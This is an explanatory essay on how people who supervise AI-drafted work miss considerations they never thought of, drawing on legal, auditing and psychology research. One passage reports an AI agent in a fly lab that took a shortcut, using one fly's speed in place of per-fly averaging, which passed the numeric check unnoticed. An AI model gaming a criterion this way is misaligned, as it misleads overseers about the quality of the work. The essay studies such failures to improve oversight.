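# Unknown unknowns in supervising AI-produced work

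## What are unknown unknowns, and what does supervising AI work involve?

An unknown unknown is a consideration that has not occurred to someone, so they do not know it is missing. A consideration is any fact, requirement or risk that affects whether a piece of work is acceptable, such as a tax deadline, a drug interaction, a permit or a bug that appears only in leap years. Anyone who signs off work eventually faces this problem. Defence contractors had a name for it by the 1960s, and lawyers and doctors have faced it for as long as they have been responsible for what other people did.

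People now hand a great deal of work to AI systems, which puts more of them in that position. The best-documented case is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to its post *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude had written more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure is based on lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and doesn't account for how difficult the code was to write. Nolan (2026) repeated the figure in *Fortune* a day later but took it from the same post, so the article doesn't independently confirm it.

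A company that builds the model is an extreme user of it, so the 80% figure can't be assumed to hold for law firms or hospitals. The change in the human's job is more likely to apply elsewhere. Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct and review work, and type much less. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of software error, which the engineer overseeing the work thought would have taken a person four years. The company also says human code review has become a bottleneck.

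### A kennel changes hands

In this deliberately simple, invented case, a client wants to buy a small boarding kennel. Her lawyer has a general practice and handles wills, house sales and occasionally small-company matters. He asks an AI system to draft a sale agreement covering the price, the lease, the equipment, the existing bookings and the two employees. The draft arrives in minutes and reads well. He checks it line by line, corrects a wrong date, tightens a loosely worded warranty and sends it to the client, who signs.

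Kennels in this town need a licence, which lapses when the owner changes. The draft contains nothing about this. The morning after completion, the client owns a kennel that she cannot legally open, and a new licence will take months. The lawyer was not careless in any ordinary sense, since he read the whole draft and everything he left in was correct.

### Lacking the answer, lacking the question

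If the lawyer had wondered whether the licence would still be valid after the sale, he could have looked up the rule, rung the council, made completion conditional on a new licence, or told the client that he didn't know. He did none of these because the question didn't occur to him.

Economists and philosophers have built formal models of this condition, which they call unawareness. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) distinguishes unawareness from uncertainty by what a person can conceive of. Someone who is uncertain about a proposition has it in mind but does not know whether it is true, while someone who is unaware of it does not have it in mind. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than of information.

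The word "conception" sounds too strong for the kennel example, because the lawyer knows what a licence is and just didn't think of it. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes this kind of inattention from lacking a concept altogether, though both count as unawareness because the possibility is absent from the person's mind. Its example of inattention comes from Sherlock Holmes, where Inspector Gregory has paid no attention to the dog that did nothing in the night until Holmes points it out. The distinction matters for supervising work because a colleague can fix inattention with one question ("what about the licence?"), but would have to teach someone a missing concept.

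Being wrong is different from being unaware. If the lawyer had thought of the licence and felt sure that it passed to the buyer, he would have held a false belief about a matter he was fully aware of. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* draws the same distinction for overconfident people generally, who have the event in mind but misjudge it. A false belief can come out in conversation, because the lawyer would state it if someone asked him what he had checked. According to the paper, overconfidence about one thing may also be related to unawareness of another. That fits the kennel case quite well, since the lawyer was confident that the agreement was complete because the licence had not crossed his mind.

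### The four-way division

The popular vocabulary comes from a press briefing on 12 February 2002, when a reporter asked Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorist groups with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied that there are known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", and that the last group tend to be the difficult ones. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) quotes the passage in a discussion of how decision theorists represent what a person does not know.

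Rumsfeld named three kinds. Later users filled in the fourth, the unknown known.

| Kind | What it is | In the kennel sale |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | A fact the person has and knows they have | The price |
| Known unknown | A question the person knows they cannot yet answer | Whether the landlord will agree to transfer the lease |
| Unknown known | Something the person knows but does not think to state or use | The buyer means to open on day one, which the lawyer never puts in his instructions |
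| Unknown unknown | A consideration that has not occurred to the person | The licence lapses on a change of owner |

The idea is far older than the briefing. The theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, passed on an epigram that sorts men into four kinds by whether they know and whether they are aware of their own knowledge or ignorance. The modern phrase developed in American weapons procurement. OSD Historical Office's *Adapting to Flexible Response*, the Pentagon's official history of buying weapons in the 1960s, describes a 1968 industry study in which Hudson Drake of North American Rockwell divided a contractor's technical problems into two kinds. The contractor was aware of some problems, believed he could solve them, and could estimate their cost fairly precisely. The others were "unanticipated unknowns", whose cost nobody could estimate. On the Air Force's C-5A transport, for example,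 engineers had to develop beryllium brakes after steel ones proved inadequate. Drake concluded that no existing procedure could guarantee a complete technical baseline for any project of nontrivial size. Every project that the industry association reviewed had needed substantial technical revision during development. Contractors soon shortened the phrase to "unk-unks".

Medical writing also used these categories before Rumsfeld did. *None too solid* (1993), an article on medical ignorance, listed known unknowns, unknown unknowns, errors (things people think they know but do not) and "tacit knowing" (things people do not know they know, or unknown knowns). It also included taboo and denial, which the four-part grid leaves out. Around the same time, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported, the surgeon Marlys Witte and the philosopher Ann Kerwin were teaching a "Curriculum of Medical Ignorance"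 at the University of Arizona, partly because Witte thought that doctors' fear of admitting ignorance stifled discovery. More recently, Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), by Thariq Shihipar, applies the four categories to what a user does and does not put in a prompt.

Machine-learning papers also use "unknown unknowns" for cases that a model gets wrong with high confidence, which is a different use of the phrase.

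### Unknown to whom?

What is unknown to one person may be routine to another. A lawyer who had handled three kennel sales would ask about the licence in the first phone call, and issuing those licences is most of the council officer's job. The C-5A brakes seem different because, by Drake's account, the problem emerged during development, and it isn't obvious who the contractor could have asked beforehand.

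*Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (2025), an engineering survey, has a scale that captures this. Level 1 is a lack of knowledge that the person recognises, and level 2 is one they are unaware of. At level 3, they are unaware of it and no current method could uncover it. The kennel licence belongs at level 2 because there are ways to uncover it, some of which take one phone call, but nothing prompts the lawyer to try them.

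Steele and Stefánsson (2021) observe in *Beyond Uncertainty* that people cannot control what they are unaware of at a given moment, but apparently learn to recognise the situations in which unawareness is likely. The lawyer could not have listed the licence among the things he was missing, but he could have noticed that he had never sold a kennel and taken that as a sign that he might be missing something.

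### Four acts of supervision

A supervisor is responsible for the result. They set the task, state the criteria the result must meet, review the result, and accept or reject it. They can fail to consider something at any of these four steps.

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), followed a computational biology team at a fruit-fly laboratory as it tested AI agents on ordinary lab work. Agents are systems that turn a goal into a plan and carry it out with software tools. Passi and Singh argue that people who use agents delegate decisions about how to do the work as well as the work itself. Anthropic similarly says that in its own engineering, humans supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.

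**Setting the task.** The laboratory team argued over how much to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and helper functions. Passi and Singh see a dilemma, since minimal guidance leaves the agent too much room to misread the goal, and maximal guidance requires the effort that delegation was meant to save. A longer prompt also doesn't solve the problem of unknown unknowns, because supervisors can only add what they have thought of. The kennel lawyer could have doubled the length of his instructions without mentioning the licence, and a system that kept strictly to his list of topics would have omitted it too.

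**Stating the criteria.** One of the team's tasks asked an agent to compare how fast flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The proper method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the team's tolerance and passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its number. Their criterion covered only the number, even though "compute per fly, then average" was a norm of the lab. This was closer to an unknown known than to an unknown unknown, because the people who wrote the check knew the rule but left it out.

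**Reviewing the result.** Ryo, the team's lead researcher, described a fault that can arise when an agent passes data between two programming languages. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that overlooks the difference can shift every label by one video frame, attaching "leg on the ground" to the wrong moment. The code runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible. This is a silent defect, a fault that passes the checks in place and produces no warning. Ryo knows to look for it because he knows both conventions, but a reviewer who had never heard of them could study the plot for hours without noticing the fault.

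That is also a reason to read less into a lack of complaints, since people do not correct faults they fail to notice. Anthropic reports that the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude has fallen steadily for a year, and treats this as evidence that the code works. Much of it probably does, but the correction rate alone cannot show whether the code has improved or staff have become less likely to notice its faults.

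**Accepting or rejecting.** The lawyer is responsible for the whole sale, so his approval covers the entire agreement, including the parts he never considered. What he doesn't know can also lead him to reject something useful. If the AI system had put a three-month gap between signing and completion, giving the client time to obtain a new licence, a lawyer who didn't know about the licence might well have removed the gap as a pointless delay. Passi and Singh say that effective oversight requires the ability to anticipate failure, which in turn requires enough understanding of the task, how the agent works and the standards of the field.

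### Errors of omission and commission

An error of commission is something wrong in the work, while an error of omission is something needed that is missing from it. The wrong date and the loose warranty in the kennel agreement were errors of commission, and the lawyer caught both by reading. The missing licence clause was an error of omission. Reading the draft more slowly would not have helped him much, because it had no sentence about licences. He needed to get the topic from memory, a checklist or another person.

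An unknown unknown depends on what a particular person knows, so it is different from an omission, which is something missing from the work. A draft with a blank marked "licence: to confirm" has an omission that everyone can see. An unknown unknown can also be an error in what the work does say. Suppose the agreement bars the seller from opening another kennel within fifty miles for ten years, but a local statute makes any such ban longer than three years void. A lawyer who has never heard of the statute will read the clause, find it clear and well drafted, and move on.

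## Why should professionals anticipate considerations they do not understand?

A client who hires a professional is paying partly for questions she would never have asked herself. The kennel buyer didn't ask about the licence and neither did her lawyer, so nobody did. A short argument makes it part of his job to have asked, even though he knew nothing about kennel licensing:

1. Clients rely on a professional for things they would not think to ask about.
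2. Some of what matters to a client lies outside the professional's own competence.
3. A specialist can help with those matters only if someone notices that the client needs one.
4. So the professional has to recognise some matters that they cannot resolve.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the client, a colleague or an official could be the one who notices. The argument also needs the claim that the professional is better placed to notice than they are.

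### Do the premises hold?

The case of Warren Nichols, a California boilermaker, shows how clients rely on lawyers. In December 1987 a piece of steel hit him on the head while he was working on scaffolding. Two months later he went to a lawyer, who had him sign a claim for workers' compensation, the benefits scheme for people hurt at work. The lawyer brought in a second lawyer to pursue the claim. According to Nichols, neither told him that he might also sue someone other than his employer, such as the general contractor on the site. Damages in such suits often greatly exceed compensation payments. He learned of the possibility in July 1989, after he stopped at a union hall on the way home from a medical appointment and the staff there sent him to a third lawyer. He then sued the first two lawyers.

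In *Nichols v. Keller* (1993), the California Court of Appeal described how injured laypeople consult lawyers. They give a partial account of the facts, ask for help in everyday terms such as "disability", and count on the lawyer to tell them what remedies exist. If the lawyer doesn't, they foreseeably fail to ask about them. The court quoted Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, who had compared lawyers with doctors. He wrote that even a mediocre physician can treat a patient who describes his ailment correctly and fully, but great physicians work out what their patients fail to disclose.

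In *Neel v. Magana* (1971), the Supreme Court of California treated a client's reliance on a lawyer's superior skill and knowledge as a right. It criticised a rule that started the time limit for malpractice suits when the lawyer made the mistake, partly because the rule ignored that right. A client who relies on a lawyer in this way may also be unable to judge the finished work, and supervisors of AI can have the same difficulty. Expert clients rely less on the professionals they hire. A company with its own tax department that hires an outside firm to draft one clause may want only that clause.

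Some of what matters almost certainly lies outside the professional's competence, at least if he is a general practitioner. The kennel sale alone involves licensing, employment, leases and tax. The lawyer could try refusing any job that includes something he can't do, but he would first have to recognise that the job includes it.

The claim that a specialist helps only if someone notices the need has more exceptions. A firm can routinely send every business sale to a licensing colleague, so that nobody working on a particular sale has to notice the need. But whoever wrote the routine had to anticipate that need, and the routine will work best for the kinds of sale they had in mind. The right person can also become involved by luck, as happened for Nichols more than sixteen months after he first saw a lawyer.

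The remaining claim is that the professional is better placed than the client to notice such considerations. The Court of Appeal relied on this comparison, reasoning that a trained lawyer is more qualified than a lay client to recognise and analyse the client's legal needs. That presumption is sensible for an injured welder and his lawyer, but less obviously true for a lawyer and an AI system that may have learned more licensing law than he has.

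### Knowing of a problem without knowing the answer

The conclusion can sound incoherent, because anticipating something seems to require understanding it. To anticipate a licence problem, the lawyer has to think of it, and once he has, he understands it at least a little.

He can because knowledge comes in grades.

| What the lawyer knows | In the kennel sale | What he can do |
|---|---|---|
| That this kind of consideration exists | Some businesses need a licence to trade, and some licences do not pass to a buyer | Nothing, until something connects it to this sale |
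| What triggers it | The business boards animals for money and is changing owner | Ask about the licence before his client signs |
| Who can settle it | The council's licensing officer | Put the question to someone who knows |
| How to settle it | The local rule, the usual wait, and whether the council allows trading in the meantime | Advise the client himself |

A lawyer who knows that licences can lapse, sees that this sale might cause one to lapse, and knows to ring the council has anticipated a problem he can't resolve, turning an unknown unknown into a known unknown. The lawyer in the example knew what a licence was and could presumably have found the council's number, but he didn't see that the sale might cause a lapse.

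Triggers can be crude. A lawyer can ask "Does anyone have to give permission for this business to run?" about kennels, pubs, taxi firms and nurseries without knowing the rules for any of them. The drawback is false alarms. The client pays for the time each query takes, and a lawyer who referred every possible question to a specialist would add very little himself. The trade-off is easy in the kennel case, since a phone call costs far less than months of closure. It is harder when the question needs a week of a specialist's time and usually turns up no problem.

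Recognising a trigger may also depend on experience that is hard to write down. Matuschak's working note *What kinds of learning will be valuable* (last updated November 2025) cites the psychologist Gary Klein's studies of intelligence officers. Officers noticed very different things in their data depending on how they framed it, and the experts did better largely because they had more frames. If lawyers are similar, one who has handled many kinds of sale will see triggers that a newcomer with a good list misses.

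None of this helps with a consideration of a kind the lawyer has never heard of, such as the statute that voids long bans on competing. The argument makes it reasonable to expect him to show the draft to a colleague when the work is unfamiliar, but not to name the statute.

### Speaking a field's language

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans described a richer form of this partial knowledge. They called it interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its work, and distinguished it from contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work. Collins had spent decades talking to physicists who study gravitational waves. In one test, he and a physicist from the field gave written answers to the same technical questions. Other gravitational-wave researchers read the answers without names and could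 not reliably tell which were Collins's.

So people can understand a field deeply without being able to do its work, which is another reason to reject the charge of incoherence. Someone with interactional expertise can brief a specialist properly, follow the reply and notice when it misses the point. But Collins and Evans held that acquiring this fluency takes long immersion among practitioners, and that reading alone is not enough. A lawyer who had spent ten years advising the council's licensing committee might have it for kennel licences, but nobody has it for every field that a business sale can touch.

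The argument in premises requires much less, because remembering one question is enough to make the lawyer ring the council. He needs to know more when he has an answer to assess. If an AI system gives him eight confidently written pages on kennel licensing, he can't judge whether they deal with the transfer just by knowing that the topic exists.

### How lawyers and auditors write the duty down

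The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct that states adapt. In the commentary to Model Rule 1.1, *Competence*, the drafters suggest that "perhaps the most fundamental legal skill" is working out what kinds of legal problem a situation may involve, a skill that goes beyond any specialised knowledge. The Nebraska Judicial Branch and the D.C. Bar publish the same comment with their own rules.

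The drafters believe that a lawyer doesn't need prior experience of a field to take on a problem in it, and that a newly admitted lawyer can be as competent as a veteran. Lawyers who lack the answer can study the field or work with someone of established competence in it, but only if they first recognise the problem. The comment describes recognising problems as a skill, with the qualifier "perhaps", and doesn't say that a lawyer who misses an issue has broken the rule.

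In Nichols's case, the Court of Appeal held that lawyers who take on a workers' compensation claim have a duty to advise the client on available remedies, including suits against third parties. More generally, even when a lawyer and client have expressly limited the job, the lawyer may have to alert the client to "reasonably apparent" legal problems outside it. The lawyer doesn't have to handle those problems, only to tell the client that they exist and that another lawyer may be needed. Sall, in an article for the Orange County bar, cites the case as an example of an implied duty to advise beyond the agreed scope. The court reversed a ruling that had ended the case early, but did not decide whether Nichols's lawyers had breached the duty or whether a suit against a third party would have succeeded.

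Auditors face the same problem when a company's accounts depend on an actuary's estimate of pension costs or a geologist's estimate of oil reserves, and their standards define more exactly how much they must understand. Under International Standard on Auditing 620, an auditor who uses an outside expert needs to know enough about the expert's field to decide the nature, scope and objectives of the expert's work and to evaluate whether that work is adequate for the audit. The evaluation covers the expert's important assumptions and methods, the source data, and whether the findings fit the other evidence. The auditor is still solely responsible for the audit opinion.

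The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees audits of companies listed in the United States, imposes similar duties in its standard AS 1210. Auditors who use a specialist must assess that person's knowledge, skill and ability, agree with them on what the work will cover, and evaluate the data, assumptions and methods behind it. The board's planning standard, AS 2101, also requires auditors to decide whether an audit needs specialised skill.

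The auditor therefore has to know more than whom to ask, but does not need to know how to do the expert's work. A lawyer handling a kennel sale, if held to the same standard, could not forward the council's reply to his client without checking that the officer had understood that the owner was changing and that the answer fitted the completion date.

### The rules for AI-assisted work

The ABA's ethics committee applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024 and reprinted in Browning and Brescia's *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*. In the committee's view, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, or help from someone who has it, but they need not become AI experts. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants summaries of many long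 contracts can read a small batch of the contracts and check the summaries against them. If those summaries are accurate, the lawyer doesn't necessarily have to read the other contracts. The lawyer remains fully responsible for the work, whatever the level of review.

That test depends on the lawyer's own reading. Suppose some of the contracts let the other side cancel if the company changes hands, and the lawyer doesn't know that such clauses matter. The lawyer may overlook one in the sample and then mark a summary that omits it as accurate. For court filings, the committee did mention omissions directly. It said lawyers should correct a draft that omits controlling legal authority, meaning law that binds the court, but they can do so only if they find out that the authority exists.

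New York's courts have since written a narrower requirement. The New York State Unified Court System's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026), in force since 1 June as Part 161 of the court rules, allows lawyers and parties to use AI to prepare court papers without disclosing it. The order also contains a model rule for individual judges, who can adopt it, write their own or add nothing, according to the New York State Bar Association's *New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Where a judge adopts the model rule, anyone who uses AI on a paper must review the paper carefully and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes or other material, and their signature certifies that they did.

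This certificate covers invented content but not omissions. A brief that cites only real cases but misses the decisive one would satisfy it. The model rule leaves the lawyer's other duties in place, and NYSBA's *AI and the Courts* describes Part 161 as largely reflecting lawyers' existing obligations. But a busy lawyer who treats the certificate as the whole job will spend the review checking citations.

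The State Bar of California's *Generative AI Practical Guidance* is broader. It states that competence requires more than detecting and removing false output, and that a lawyer needs stronger controls as an AI system gets more autonomy. The bar's *Agenda Item 6.3* explains that the 2026 update responds to a request from the state's supreme court to consider addressing AI agents.

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, finds that New York's rules and the ABA opinion together give lawyers three duties: to understand the tool, to verify its output in proportion to the task, and to review and certify the result. Williams argues that all three amount to what automation researchers call appropriate reliance, which means accepting a tool's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Lawyers can do this only with evidence of how often the tool fails at the task, how serious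 the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them.

Williams finds that no such body of evidence exists for most AI-assisted legal work, and that courts and bar associations instead prescribe training, policies and human review. In one federal case from Mississippi, a lawyer filed documents containing AI fabrications even though the firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. Williams's exception is software that sorts a fixed collection of documents for a lawsuit. Because the collection is fixed, reviewers can label a sample and measure how many of the relevant documents the software found. A drafted agreement has no equivalent list of everything it should contain, and Williams also argues that reviewing a draft cannot reveal its omissions.

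According to Williams, a New York State Bar Association committee questioned in its 2026 ethics guidelines whether "supervision-without-understanding" can work, but still told lawyers to vet tools for reliability, accuracy and security.

Whether the doubt is justified depends on what the supervisor fails to understand. A lawyer can supervise a tool without knowing how it produces a sentence, if there is good evidence about where it fails. A lawyer can also supervise a draft on an unfamiliar subject with a specialist's help, if the lawyer notices that the draft involves that subject. The doubt seems justified in the case of the kennel lawyer, who didn't know what to look for. Knowing more about language models would have helped him only if it had made him suspect that the draft was incomplete.

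Supervisors may eventually no longer need some of the knowledge they need today. When Matuschak used GPT-4, by now an old model, to translate code between two programming languages, he had to know both because it made mistakes, even though it had all the information the task required. He expects the need for such knowledge to last longer in ill-defined work such as urban planning and public policy, where people have to communicate what they want and often discover it only by doing the task. The kennel sale involves both kinds of knowledge. A better system could find the licensing rule itself, but somebody would still have to tell it that the buyer meant to open on day one.

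### Foresight and the scope of the job

The law mostly does not require professionals to foresee the unforeseeable, because it measures them against their peers. The California Court of Appeal defined the duty as using the skill, prudence and diligence that other members of the profession commonly possess and exercise. The D.C. Bar's Rule 1.1 sets a similar standard, the skill and care that other lawyers generally give clients in similar matters. In a footnote to Opinion 512, the ABA committee quotes *Smith v. Lewis*, a 1975 California case, under which lawyers must know the elementary principles that well-informed attorneys commonly know and must find the less familiar rules that standard research would readily turn up.

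By that measure, the kennel lawyer is probably at fault, because a competent general practitioner would likely have asked whether the business needed a licence. The engineers who found that steel brakes were unsuitable for the C-5A are easier to excuse, unless other engineers at the time would have foreseen the problem. Expert witnesses often disagree about what a competent professional would have anticipated. Nichols filed a declaration from a certified specialist in workers' compensation law, who said that both lawyers fell below the standard of care by failing to advise him about a civil suit, its deadline, or the need to consult someone else.

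The peer standard works better for assigning blame than for protecting clients. If every general practitioner in the county would have missed the kennel licence, the lawyer has met the standard, but his client still can't open. There is also little settled practice in reviewing AI-drafted work to judge him by. But the standard can rise. Opinion 512 says it is conceivable that lawyers will eventually have to use generative AI to complete certain tasks competently. If competent lawyers start asking an AI system what a draft has left out, a lawyer who never asks will look careless.

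The other objection is that a professional may agree to do only part of a job. Nichols's lawyers said they had taken on only a compensation claim. The trial court agreed, adding that a lawyer need not advise on every alternative "no matter how remote or tenuous". The Court of Appeal accepted that lawyers can limit their work and need not mention every possibility, but held that they must make the limits very clear. A compensation lawyer should warn the client that there may be other remedies the lawyer will not investigate, and that the client should consult someone else about them.

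This works well when the lawyer can name what he is leaving out. If he had told the buyer, "I am not advising you on the kennel's licence," she would have gone straight to the council. A lawyer who hasn't thought of the licence can only warn her in general terms that other legal issues may arise. That warning may help him if she sues, but it gives her no particular reason to ring the council before she signs.

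## Why do people not see what they have left out?

The kennel lawyer took the agreement to be finished because the clauses in front of him were sound. People usually judge work, their own or somebody else's, by what it contains, because a missed consideration leaves nothing for them to examine. Vanity and laziness can make the problem worse, but even someone who is entirely honest about the faults in what she produced can overrate it because she doesn't see what she left out.

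### The words that players missed

The psychologists Deanna Caputo and David Dunning tested this in a series of experiments in 2005. In one, people played Boggle, a game of finding words in a four-by-four grid of letters. They had three minutes for each of three puzzles, then rated how well they had done and how good they were at the game. The researchers gave some people puzzles containing many more words, so the number of words a player missed depended partly on the puzzle.

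Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, reports how closely the players' ratings of themselves followed the words they found and the words they missed. In ratings of ability, words found had a weight of 0.63 and words missed had a weight of zero. After the researchers told the players how many words they had missed, the weight on words found barely changed, at 0.59, but the weight on words missed became −0.29, so players who had missed more rated themselves lower. Ratings of performance changed in the same way, although the effect of missed words on them was only borderline significant.

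The players knew they had missed some words. On average they guessed that they had missed 18, when the true figure was 154, and their guesses were not reliably related to the number they had missed. Admitting that a list is incomplete therefore helps only a little, because a person can admit it and still have no idea how much is missing.

A sample puzzle in Dunning's chapter contains 15 words, among them "ink" and "kop". Almost anyone who misses "ink" knows the word but overlooked it, while many people who miss "kop" have never come across it. The player can't tell inattention from a missing concept, because in both cases the word is absent from the player's list.

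Caputo and Dunning found the same thing in other tasks. *You can't be blamed for the unknown unknowns* (Jarrett, 2005) describes two of them, in which students looked for an artist's name hidden in his pictures and for grammatical mistakes in a passage of text. The students judged themselves far more accurately once they learned what they had missed.

In the experiment closest to professional review, researchers emailed psychology graduate students across the United States and asked them to criticise the methods of four studies. The researchers had written varying numbers of flaws into the studies. When the students rated their own critiques, they did not take into account how many flaws they had missed. After learning about the missed flaws, they lowered their ratings of their skill in research methods, but not of the skills they used in their own research. They seem not to have concluded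 that they could also overlook flaws in their own studies.

In a final experiment, the researchers had people bet money to check whether they meant what they said. Boggle players who had seen the words they had missed bet less on beating another student.

One encouraging result is that people took their omissions seriously once they knew about them. But the researchers could show people what they had missed only because they had a complete list. Caputo and Dunning point out that no such list exists for designing an important building or writing a country song, and the same is true of drafting a kennel sale. They end their paper by conceding that it could surely be improved in ways they couldn't identify.

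### A car that will not start

A reviewer usually starts with something that looks finished, whereas the Boggle players started with an empty sheet of paper. A 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein is closer to the reviewer's position. They used a fault tree, a diagram engineers draw to break a failure down into its possible causes, for a car that would not start. The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism) and a seventh called "all other problems". Participants estimated how many failures out of every hundred belonged to each branch.

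Other participants saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. The causes on those branches still occurred, so their share should have moved to "all other problems". The researchers calculated the expected size of that share from the answers of people who had seen the full tree.

| Who | Branches removed | Share "all other problems" should have had | Share it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 47% | 14% |
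| Students | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61% | 23% |
| Garage mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44% | 22% |

The mechanics did better than the students who saw the same shortened tree, but they still found only about half of the missing share. They were experienced, dealt with ignition faults for a living, and knew that such a fault can stop a car from starting. Yet most of them did not notice that the tree left out the ignition.

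Some of the shortfall may arise because people who see no ignition branch still think of ignition faults but file them under "other engine problems". That can't account for all of it, because the students who saw that tree also raised their estimates for the battery and the fuel system a good deal. The researchers also told people to think about how complete the tree was, but this helped only partly.

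Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general account of such effects in 1994, which they called support theory. Its main claim is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person. The judged probability of hypothesis A rather than hypothesis B is A's share of the total:

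P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A as described. Under the theory, spelling out what a description includes tends to increase its support, either by reminding people of possibilities they had forgotten or by making those possibilities more vivid. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students put the chance that a random death was from natural causes at 58%. When the researchers asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average answers added up to 73%.

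Suppose the kennel lawyer's support for "the agreement is complete" is 9 and his support for "something is missing" is 1 (the numbers are invented). He judges the chance that something is missing to be 1 in 10. A colleague then asks whether the licence, the planning permission, the insurance or something else might be missing. If each of these four possibilities has a support of 1, the total for "something is missing" is 4, and the judged chance rises to 4 in 13, or about 31%, even though the agreement has not changed.

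This explains why a catch-all such as "all other problems" does so little to protect people from overlooking causes. It covers every cause they forgot but brings almost none of them to mind. An "any other issues?" question at the end of a review form has the same weakness.

Spelling things out doesn't always make people more accurate, though. When the students in Tversky and Koehler's study estimated the share of deaths from each natural and unnatural cause, their average estimates added up to well over 100%. A reviewer with a long list of specific worries may similarly overestimate the danger, which matters for the checklists discussed in a later section. The list will also leave out whatever its writer didn't think of.

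### Are the least skilled the least aware?

The people who know least about a task should miss the most and be the least likely to realise it. In a well-known paper, *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that the skills needed to do a task well are often the same ones needed to judge whether someone has done it well. A person who doesn't know the rules of grammar will write bad sentences and fail to recognise them as bad.

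Researchers gave Cornell students tests of humour, logic and grammar and asked them how they had done. For the humour test, 65 students rated 30 jokes, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. Students in the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile, meaning they had outdone about 12% of the group, but they placed themselves at the 58th. In logic, the bottom quarter also scored at the 12th percentile and thought their scores were at the 62nd. They believed they had answered about 14 of the 20 questions correctly but had answered fewer than 10. The grammar results were similar.

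This pattern became famous as the Dunning–Kruger effect, but there is a serious statistical objection to the usual reading of it. When two measures are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, which is called regression to the mean. The students with the lowest scores were therefore almost bound to guess higher than they scored. Kruger and Dunning acknowledged this, but replied that regression alone should have produced errors of about the same size at the top and the bottom, and the weakest students' errors were much larger.

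*Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) recounts Krueger and Mueller's answer from 2002, which was that people in general rate themselves above average, and that this tendency combined with regression to the mean makes the errors lopsided. If every student in the logic study had ignored their own performance and guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter would have overrated themselves by 53 points, and the top quarter, who were at the 86th percentile, would have underrated themselves by 21. The real errors were 50 and 18. So the logic results look very much like those of a group in which nobody, skilled or unskilled, had much idea how they had done compared with others.

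Noise in the tests also makes low scorers look more overconfident than they are. A fairly good student who has a bad day lands in the bottom quarter, and her sensible opinion of herself then looks inflated. When Krueger and Mueller corrected their own data for unreliable tests, much of the overestimation disappeared. Burson, Larrick and Klayman added in 2006 that the pattern depends on how hard the task seems. On tasks that felt difficult, everyone thought they had done worse than their peers, so the weakest performers were quite accurate and the best ones were far too modest.

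Ehrlinger and colleagues, who included Kruger and Dunning, replied with studies that used exams students were taking anyway, a college debating tournament, corrections for unreliable measurement and incentives for accuracy. They concluded that poor performers still lacked insight and that the rival explanations failed. In the tournament, the weakest quarter of debaters thought they were winning nearly 60% of their matches but were winning only 22%. The incentives are good evidence against the idea that weak performers know the truth and prefer not to admit it. They are weak evidence against regression to the mean, which would also affect guesses made with an incentive. A meta-analysis in the same paper tested the mechanism more directly. It traced the weak performers' inflated rankings mainly to errors about their own work, whereas errors about their peers would have supported Burson's explanation.

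Replicating the original pattern can't settle the dispute either. *Characterizing illusions of competence in introductory chemistry students* found it in more than a thousand students across nine course sections, but regression to the mean and general optimism would produce the same pattern just as reliably.

Two of Kruger and Dunning's other tests are more useful, because they don't rely on comparing people's scores with their guesses about those scores. In one, the researchers invited the best and worst grammar students back some weeks later and had them mark five other students' tests. The best students' marks correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, and the worst students' marks at 0.37. The weaker group did not lower their opinion of themselves after seeing better answers than their own. The experiment had only 36 participants, but it measured the ability to tell good work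 from bad, which a supervisor needs.

In the other test, 140 students answered logic problems, and a random half then had a ten-minute lesson in logic. Everyone then went back over their own answers. The lesson helped poor performers recognise how limited their ability was. Regression can't easily explain the difference between the two groups, because students were assigned to the lesson at random. But the lesson is somewhat like showing Boggle players the words they missed, since it gave students the means to see mistakes they had overlooked.

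So the strongest claim about the unskilled is less well supported than its fame suggests, and the popular version, that the weakest performers think they are better than the strongest, is wrong. Yarkoni (2010), in *what the Dunning-Kruger effect is and isn't*, points out that in the 1999 data the weakest performers greatly overestimated themselves but still typically rated themselves a little below people who were good at the task. The finding that people who know less about something are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, in their own work and in other people's, holds up better.

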